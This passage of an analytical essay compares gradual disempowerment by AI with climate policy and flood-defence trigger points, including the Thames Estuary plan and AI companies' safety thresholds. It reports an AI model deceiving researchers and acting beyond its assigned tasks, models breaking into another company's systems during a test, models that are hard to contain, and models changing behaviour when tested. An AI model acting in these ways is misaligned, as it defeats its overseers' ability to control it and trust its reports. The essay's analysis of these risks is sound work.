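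These measures can easily point in different directions. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Suppose that AI makes the economy ten times larger while their share falls to 12%:

- workers' income before: 60% of 100 = 60
- workers' income after: 12% of 1,000 = 120

Workers would earn twice as much as before, but their share of total income would fall to a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that visible prosperity could hide it.

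*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence count requires value judgements. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to restore their influence, which would be very hard to observe. The bank that lets an AI system approve its loans can count the approvals, but it would have to switch the system off to find out whether its staff could manage without it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Disempowerment spirals* makes a similar point about organisations in general, and adds that discovering the problem after the critical threshold is no help.

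Counting the people who still take part could also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. The work of these teams could reflect human values less and less even while every team still had human members.

Researchers also do not agree on how gradual AI failure would happen. In 1979 Jule Charney's panel at least knew which physical theory to check, whereas a similar panel on AI would first have to choose one. Christiano emphasises goals that are easy to measure, Kulveit and colleagues emphasise competition, and Kasirzadeh emphasises harms that reinforce one another. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds short-sighted policy.

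*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the debate "both diverse and divided". It summarises three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might rule over people, leave them unable to get what they want, or make the main decisions about humanity's future. A historian could date the start of AI rule much more easily than the start of the other two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

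These gaps make turning points harder to recognise for AI than they were for climate. Filling them might help less than people hope, though. The delegates at Noordwijk had an accurate figure for carbon dioxide, but they could not tell from it whether their meeting was the decisive one.

### Delay and speed

Warming lags behind emissions, but scientists can estimate how much more warming the gases already in the air will cause. Harm from AI might also appear late, because the benefits come first and hide it. Nobody can calculate from today's uses of AI how much influence people are already bound to lose.

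Some of the loss may even come before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If students avoid accountancy for that reason, there will be fewer accountants even if AI turns out to be bad at the job.

Nearly everyone who compares the two problems expects AI to move faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the process is gradual only by comparison with the usual story of a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement, but it shows the timescale some people in the field have in mind.

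Governments took six years to recover from the failed Copenhagen climate conference and reach an agreement in Paris. If an AI failure took six years, a second conference on that schedule would come too late. But the speed could make officials more careful, because they would still be in office when the effects of their decisions appeared. Lock-in would also work differently. A coal plant runs for 40 years, whereas a bank can replace its software in months but would need longer to replace the loan officers who retired.

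Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano's post, doubted that there would be a long ambiguous period. He thought that if people had fairly reliable AI, they would immediately use it to make more reliable AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, future historians would have a fairly short period to examine, much more like a critical juncture than the decades of climate policy.

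### Who decides and who gains

Writers disagree about whether AI involves more decision-makers than climate change or fewer. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 Substack essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says AI involves more diverse actors. Both claims can be right, because they may refer to different decisions. A few companies build the most capable systems, and millions of organisations decide how much to rely on them.

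Gradual failure happens mainly through those millions of decisions, which resemble the many separate decisions to burn coal. But the few companies at the top could limit what everyone else can adopt, much as a few chemical companies could stop making CFCs. No such group controlled the supply of fossil fuels. This is the clearest way in which AI offers a better chance of deliberate choice than climate did. That advantage may not last. The Substack essay also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who say that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

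The people who gain from inaction are easier to compare. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people already have the knowledge and technology they need to act on climate, but that vested interests, misinformation and economic structures hold back action. In AI, companies gain by resisting regulation and governments gain by getting ahead of their rivals. Ordinary users benefit too, including many who would later lose influence. The Substack essay contrasts AI with fossil fuels, which nobody claimed would cure cancer. That contrast is a little unfair, because fossil fuels had already brought heating, travel and cheap goods to the people campaigners were asking to give them up.

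*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses case studies of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented data while governments were deciding what to do, but it explicitly does not assume that AI companies have the same motives. Many people in the AI industry have openly acknowledged the danger, which few in the oil industry did for much of the history of the climate movement. But Exxon's own scientists forecast warming accurately, and the oil industry's lobbying mattered most once governments seriously considered limits. AI companies' warnings are likewise weak evidence of how they would respond to a costly binding limit.

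Delay can have opposite effects in AI and climate policy. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that slowing AI down helps with safety, whereas red tape now mostly obstructs the clean energy projects that would reduce emissions. It also predicts that AI safety measures will cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That may be true of the measures themselves, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that limits on AI also mean giving up some of its benefits. The more valuable those benefits are, the harder companies will try to get around the limits.

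### Whether AI can influence the decision

Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system that advises a minister can affect what she believes about AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how this could happen with a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as the user stops checking its answers, and those answers affect how soon she stops. A test before release might correctly show that no single answer could do much harm, but still miss this growth in influence.

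Christiano described a later stage on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that if humans delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they will eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AI systems, will oppose the reversal.

If regulators relied on AI to draft the rules for AI, assess the evidence and warn them of problems, they might have no independent source to consult. They would still have the legal power to choose differently, but they would lose much of their ability to tell when they should. The closest parallel in climate policy is lock-in, but people who depended on coal still had to persuade others, who could consult scientists with no stake in coal.

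This possibility, the lack of a measure and the greater speed together suggest that people would find it even harder to spot a turning point for AI than for climate. But these reasons are specific to AI, so studying Noordwijk does not strengthen them.

### What other writers take from climate

Most published comparisons focus more on how to campaign or regulate than on missed decisions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) advises policymakers to borrow from climate policy and public health, because AI increasingly shows the feedback loops and cascading effects familiar in those fields. *The AI Risk Spectrum* prefers the Montreal Protocol as a model and attributes its success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries.

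A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, calls AI "like climate change on steroids". The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of catastrophic warming justified strong policies. The essay applies his argument to AI and adds that AI's worst risks may be only a few years away. It also suggests taxing AI companies' profits and saving the money in a public fund, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil revenue.

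The three essays that draw the most detailed comparisons give noticeably different advice:

| | Second Thoughts | *Notes from the other existential risk* | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Enough to prepare, since the most serious risks come later | Possibly less than climate campaigners had | Very little, so work must begin immediately |
| What will bring change? | Patient organisations with good political relationships | A broad public movement | Laws passed by Congress |
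| Can AI companies be allies? | Yes, some already support safety work | Perhaps, but some may use rivalry with China to avoid strict rules | Yes, though none has an incentive to slow down alone |

The papers disagree about time partly because of when they were written. Second Thoughts supported its case for patience with the large American climate law of 2022, which it attributed to decades of preparation. A Republican Congress has since cut back much of that law. In 2023 the law seemed to show that patient preparation worked, but that success now looks less secure. The lesson drawn from climate history can therefore depend on the year in which the account ends.

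Resources expresses hope that policymakers will treat Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of disrupting power grids and banks, as a warning shot. The Substack essay is more doubtful that a crisis is enough. It cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change also requires a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. After the shock, some people replied that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards, and news coverage turned to other topics. Christiano had made a related point in 2019, that people may not respond until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them.

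Second Thoughts and the Substack essay both warn against treating a number such as 1.5 °C as a cliff edge. Second Thoughts makes one exception for AI, the point at which it escapes human control, but says nobody knows where that point lies. This differs seriously from Kasirzadeh's account, in which regulators would need to find such thresholds. These may not exist if harm simply grows with each step.

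### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes people as far too passive. In both accounts, feedback loops only make the danger worse. He expects opposing feedback as well, because people who lose their jobs or autonomy organise, strike and vote. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike partly over AI. He also expects countries to respond differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

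He therefore predicts branching paths rather than a single slide. Society might even change course because enough people expect the technology, before it arrives, and he calls such a break a "social singularity". If he is right, gradual AI failure would have more recognisable turning points than the accounts suggest, because strikes, elections and new laws all have dates. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, one of his examples, settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks and shaped the network for generations.

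Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Climate policy had protests, lawsuits and school strikes, and total emissions still reached a record in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues also briefly discuss resistance. They expect competitors to overtake those who hold back, and think AI-equipped police could make effective protest much harder. Jedlička's stronger point is that they should explain when this would happen and when it would not. He does not provide a procedure for determining this himself, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt.

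*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises almost the opposite worry. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. The post asks whether a society could recognise the problem and coordinate a response if public understanding had already declined. If it could not, the best chance to prevent a gradual failure may have come before AI contributed much to it.

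### Whether the danger is real

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject the premise that an AI catastrophe is likely soon. AI companies expect to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and then use it to build something more capable. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that nobody has a precise plan for doing so and that unknown obstacles could stop progress. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be minuscule. They consider climate change the real existential risk and worry that the race to build AGI will worsen it, because AI is expected to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030.

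Their conclusion is stronger than their argument supports. If nobody knows how to build AGI, that is a reason to be uncertain about when it will arrive, and they call the companies' claim "highly uncertain". But uncertainty alone cannot make the probability tiny, and it didn't for climate in 1979, when published estimates of the eventual warming varied enormously. AI systems already do much of the work of AI research, so there is some basis for expecting them to speed it up further.

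The objection also applies less to gradual failure than to a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. They do assume that AI will eventually outperform people at most cognitive work, so a long halt in progress would undermine much of their argument. But Hattiangadi and colleagues place full responsibility for the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI, which left persistent models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. That fits the gradual accounts quite well, in which the trouble also starts when people delegate more than they supervise.

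### Reasoning from one case

Even if AI shared every relevant feature with climate change, one case would be weak evidence for a general rule. Suppose someone is undecided between two views about problems in which harm builds up slowly. On one view, 90% of them have no deciding moment, and on the other, only half do. Having learned that climate had none, she should favour the first view, but only moderately:

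0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

The thinning of the ozone layer is another such problem. CFCs stay in the air for decades, the damage appears late, and large companies profited from them. Yet in 1987 governments made a decision that turned out to matter enormously. If she counts the Montreal Protocol as a deciding moment, her confidence in the first view falls to about 26%:

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 26%

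She could reply that ozone was a different kind of problem, because few companies made CFCs and they had substitutes to sell. In that case, climate policy lacked a deciding moment mainly because there were many producers and no comparable substitutes, rather than because harm built up slowly. AI resembles ozone in that a few companies build the most capable systems, but it resembles climate in its lack of substitutes. Second Thoughts argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper or better than unsafe AI.

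People also chose climate for this comparison because they already knew it had gone badly, and scholars of critical junctures warn against looking only at cases with one outcome. Researchers have other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the use of one of the most popular.

Some of the closest precedents for a gradual loss of influence come from outside environmental history. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Historians can propose several turning points in that decline, including the Reform Act of 1832 and the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, but none of them decided the outcome alone. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their history cannot show what happens when nobody needs human workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

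## Setting decision points before the outcome is known

If people can seldom recognise a turning point when it comes, they can try to create one beforehand. Climbers on high mountains often agree on a turnaround time before they set out. If they have not reached the summit by two in the afternoon, for example, they go back down, however close they are. They decide early because they can't know exactly when it will stop being safe to continue, and they know they will be tired and reluctant to give up. Their rule is an example of a trigger point, a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to decide or act once it is met.

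Flood engineers use the same idea over much longer periods. They don't know how fast the sea will rise, and a new barrier takes decades to plan and build. If they start too early, they may waste a lot of money, and if they start too late, the city floods.

### Adaptive pathways

Planners usually choose the best plan for the future they think most likely, or one that would work tolerably in most futures. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, suggest planning a sequence of actions instead, and deciding in advance when to move from one to the next. Their method has eight steps:

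1. Describe the system and define success in measurable terms.
2. Compare that definition with the present and with a range of possible futures, assuming no new policies, to find where they fall short.
3. List the actions that might help.
4. Estimate how long each action would go on working in each future. The conditions in which it no longer meets the objectives are its adaptation tipping point, and the time when they arrive is its "sell-by date".
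5. Join the actions into pathways, so that a new one starts when the last is no longer enough.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways that suit people with different priorities.
7. Decide what to monitor, and which values should trigger further action.
8. Write a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait.

Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map. In their hypothetical example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then transfer to action A or D, which would work for a century in every scenario, or to B, which would last only about five years. They can also choose C, which would last the century in all but one scenario, in which they would have to transfer again.

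The dates on such a map can be rough. For the lower Rhine in the Netherlands, Haasnoot and colleagues defined success as a century without floods or harm to nature, and with water shortages no more than about once in ten years. They estimated that existing arrangements would suffice for about 30 years and that improvements would add about ten. This case is a heavily simplified illustration, and they acknowledge an older warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

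### The Thames Estuary

London has been trying a similar method since 2012, when the British government approved a plan called Thames Estuary 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, relies on 330 km of walls and embankments and nine large barriers. The plan's biggest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river in east London. Operators close the gates when they expect a tide to overtop the walls upstream, according to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

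The Thames Barrier's operators can't keep closing the gates more often as the sea rises. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* gives an upper limit of 50 closures a year on average, because engineers need the rest of the time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for more tides. The projected number of closures therefore shows how long landowners and the Environment Agency have to raise the walls.

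The agency monitors ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) summarises the first review, from 2016:

| Indicator | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sea level | Rising by about 4.5 mm a year, slightly faster than the plan assumed |
| Peak storm surge | No trend, and no data on waves |
| Peak river flow | No trend, despite record rainfall in the winter of 2013–14 |
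| Condition of defences | 98% fair or good, against a target of 97% |
| Operation of the barriers | No trend in closures, but forecasts not yet accurate enough |
| Development | 551,000 homes, up from 500,000 |
| Erosion and deposition | Little information on recent changes |
| Habitat | No accurate measurement of the land between high and low tide |
| Land-use planning | No results, because the agency was still working out a method |
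| Public attitudes | Steady nationally, with no survey of the estuary itself |

Half of the indicators lacked some useful data, even though most describe physical things that engineers know how to measure. The Environment Agency did not change the plan. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the next review, in 2021, found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the past few decades and that the defences were deteriorating faster.

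The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several deadlines that the agency changed this time. Landowners and the agency must now raise the upstream walls by 2050 instead of 2065. Brand and Haigh attribute that change to simulations of future barrier closures, which took account of new climate data and natural cycles in the tides. The agency must choose what to do about the Thames Barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, so that it has time to obtain approval before construction starts. It also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream walls, up from five. The agency made the last two changes mainly because officials had underestimated how long it takes to get defences built, rather than because of changes in the sea.

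Several options for the barrier have very similar costs and benefits, so the agency is keeping all seven open. That takes work, because land near the Thames is in great demand. Until it chooses, the agency needs rights to the land for every option, including downstream sites it may never use.

### How early a trigger has to be

A useful trigger point needs an indicator that people can measure, a warning that comes earlier than the time they need to act, and somebody who is bound to decide. The second requirement involves some arithmetic:

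trigger level = limit − yearly change × (years between checks + years needed to act)

Suppose a sea wall stops being high enough once the sea has risen by 40 cm. The sea rises by half a centimetre a year, officials check every five years, and raising the wall takes 15 years. Up to 20 years can pass between the sea reaching the trigger level and the work being finished, so officials have to set the trigger at 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 30 cm. If the rise speeds up to 1 cm a year, the trigger has to be 20 cm. A town where the sea had already risen by 25 cm would then have missed its trigger, even though it had followed its own rules.

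Something like this may have happened in London. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed officials say the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Heavy use has worn it out faster than expected and left too little time for repairs. The Environment Agency's published date for a replacement is 2070, and the agency allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. If all 30 years are necessary, a replacement due between 2050 and 2060 needs a decision between 2020 and 2030. The officials also expect the barrier to close 50 times a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

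The agency also depends on councils and landowners for much of the work, and they have told it that their responsibilities need to be clearer. The plan is stronger on measurement than on warning time or on specifying who has to act.

### Safety thresholds at AI companies

Anthropic published the first set of trigger points for advanced AI in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic (2026) calls its rules "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make dangerous weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

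The rules led Anthropic to develop better filters for dangerous requests to comply with ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. But it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

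Warning time is therefore a much bigger problem for AI companies than for flood engineers. Anthropic's first policy tried to provide warning time by requiring a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the next threshold. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation is too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, or sooner if a model had advanced enough, because its teams had been rushing them.

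These rules bind only the company that wrote them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust that helps govern the company. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but that is much weaker than requiring them to stop at the thresholds they publish.

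### Indicators of lost influence

Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do. In the accounts of gradual failure, people lose influence because of how much they come to rely on AI, which can grow for years without any new capability. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed some measures, but each of them has gaps, and it is often unclear who would have to respond:

| Indicator | What it could miss | Who could be bound to act |
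|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Workers who keep their pay but lose their say | Governments, through taxes and ownership rules |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | Decisions that a person approves without understanding them | Company boards and regulators |
| Share of popular content that people create | People repeating ideas that they got from AI | Nobody in particular |
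| Complexity of new laws | Simple laws that only AI systems can apply | Legislatures |

None of these measures shows whether people could take control back. A regulator could test that directly by requiring a bank to run its lending without AI for one day a year, like a fire drill. Suppose the bank in the earlier example needs 100 experienced loan officers to do this. It has 200, loses 20 a year and takes three years to train a new one. If it checks its numbers yearly, it must allow for up to four years of losses, so it must start training replacements when it has 100 + 20 × 4 = 180 left. It reaches that number after one year, when the AI system looks like a complete success and the bank still has far more loan officers than it needs.

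Such a drill has a measurable result, gives early warning and makes it clear who is responsible, but it tests only one organisation at a time. If every bank passed but officials could no longer judge whether the AI lending criteria were fair, people would have lost influence that the drill did not measure.

One of Anthropic's newer thresholds, "high-stakes sabotage", comes closer to the problem because it depends partly on how AI is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested, and perhaps later in governments. But the threshold addresses harm caused by an AI system, and a ministry could lose the ability to manage without its AI advisers even if they were honest and obedient.

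### Three decisions in 2026

AI companies made or debated three important decisions about these limits in 2026. The four questions about Noordwijk also apply to these decisions, although much of the evidence is still missing.

In February Anthropic gave up its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which many people had understood as a promise to pause. It argued that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen. The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It does not require a delay in a close race with careless rivals, which is the case people worry about most.

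Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, or relied on an existing escape clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They came to think that dropping the promise openly was better than either. But they say Anthropic could have bound itself in smaller ways, by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models.

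Nobody can yet say whether keeping the promise would have changed the outcome. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and if they were right, it gave up very little by dropping the promise. Many people recognised the decision as important at the time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported it as the end of a pledge to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic could still formally restore the promise, and it revised the policy three more times by the end of May. But restoring it may no longer be possible in practice if competitors have since weakened their own rules, as Williams and Freund feared they would.

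In September, OpenAI decided the other way and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to be a major improvement at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

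OpenAI could have gone ahead with the release, and the tests gave a warning in time to prevent it. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes respect its own limit at a commercial cost. The cost was modest, since Mowshowitz's *AI #195* noted the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Whether shelving the model prevented any serious harm is unknown and may remain so, because nobody can observe what it would have done with millions of users. Gordon MacDonald's warning about synthetic fuels is obscure for a similar reason, since decisions that go well rarely become famous turning points.

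On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown they were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

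In early December this choice is still open, so nobody can say whether the companies have missed a chance or how long the chance will last. The employees can see that the decision matters, as politicians could before Copenhagen, but most have no power to make it. The choice between releasing the models and keeping them internal may also matter less than it seems. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it for its own research, its staff may come to depend on it in ways that no outsider can check. Stopping training and keeping models internal would look the same to customers, but they have very different implications for a gradual loss of control.

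### Moving the trigger, gaming it and ignoring it

A company that writes its own trigger points can also move them when they become inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would lead only to further tests, instead of stricter safeguards as before. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In 2026 it replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one, roughly equal to the higher of the two. Anthropic gave reasons for the first two changes, and those reasons may be right. For example, it argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so a few employees who might steal a model made little difference. But when a company saves money by making a change, a reader can't easily tell whether it is correcting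 a mistake or making an excuse.

Flood planners also revise their plans, but the Environment Agency fixes the height its walls must reach and changes only the dates, so everyone can see whether it has lowered the standard. AI companies could do the same, and could agree to tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after an outside body approves the change. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

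Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member defended the new flexibility as better than tying the company "to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change his mind when he heard the sirens. Trigger points exist for the same reason, because the people who set them expect to want to change their minds later. Unlike AI companies, though, Odysseus knew exactly which danger he would face and how long it would last.

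Thresholds also give people a reason to manipulate the measurement. Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. By contrast, the Environment Agency has little to gain from misreading a tide gauge, and the tide would soon expose the mistake. An AI model may also change its behaviour when it detects a test. Outside testers and several different indicators would make manipulation harder. When a result is unclear, companies can also assume that the model has passed the threshold, as Anthropic has done, which removes much of the benefit of keeping the result unclear.

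Frequent false alarms are harder to avoid, because important decisions are so rare. Whether an alarm is worth answering depends on the cost of the answer:

respond if: share of alarms that are correct × harm prevented > cost of responding

If only 1.8% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example, and responding to a correct one would prevent 1,000 units of harm, any response that does less than 18 units of harm itself is worthwhile. An extra month of tests might fall below that limit when a long pause would not. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for this by having some triggers lead to small corrections and others to a complete reassessment of the plan. But this calculation leaves out people's patience, and after the tenth false alarm they may skip even the small response. Repeated climate deadlines probably lost attention this way, though it was also true that nobody was obliged to act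 when they passed. A trigger that always leads to the same routine check is easier to take seriously.

### Policy windows

A crisis may not be enough to make governments act. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams of policymaking that mostly run separately. In the first, officials come to see something as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a new statistic. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during what Kingdon called a policy window. The window can close quickly, because attention moves on, officials leave or nobody has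 a workable proposal ready.

In 1988 Americans recognised climate change as a problem but had no cheap replacement for coal, and in 2009 they had a detailed bill but too few votes in the Senate. Anthropic had a similar experience. It hoped that governments would see the danger and act when models reached its thresholds, but by February 2026 it had concluded that government action was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". A threshold can at best show people that they have a problem, and they still need a proposal and the votes to pass it.

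Advocates can prepare the proposal in advance, as the Environment Agency does when it secures land for barriers that it may never build, but the votes are harder to arrange. It is also much easier to say that a window was open once a law has passed, which is a problem for Kingdon's account and for claims about missed turning points in general. But Kingdon noticed that some windows open on a schedule, when a law expires or a budget falls due, and legislators can create those deliberately. For instance, they could allow banks to let AI set lending criteria for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Legislators would then face the decision even if nobody had raised an alarm, and if they did nothing, people would go back to setting the criteria.

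The Thames reviews follow the calendar in the same way. The latest addition to the Environment Agency's web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), dated 6 August 2026, is a summary of the 15-year monitoring review. The agency carried out that review without waiting for a flood.
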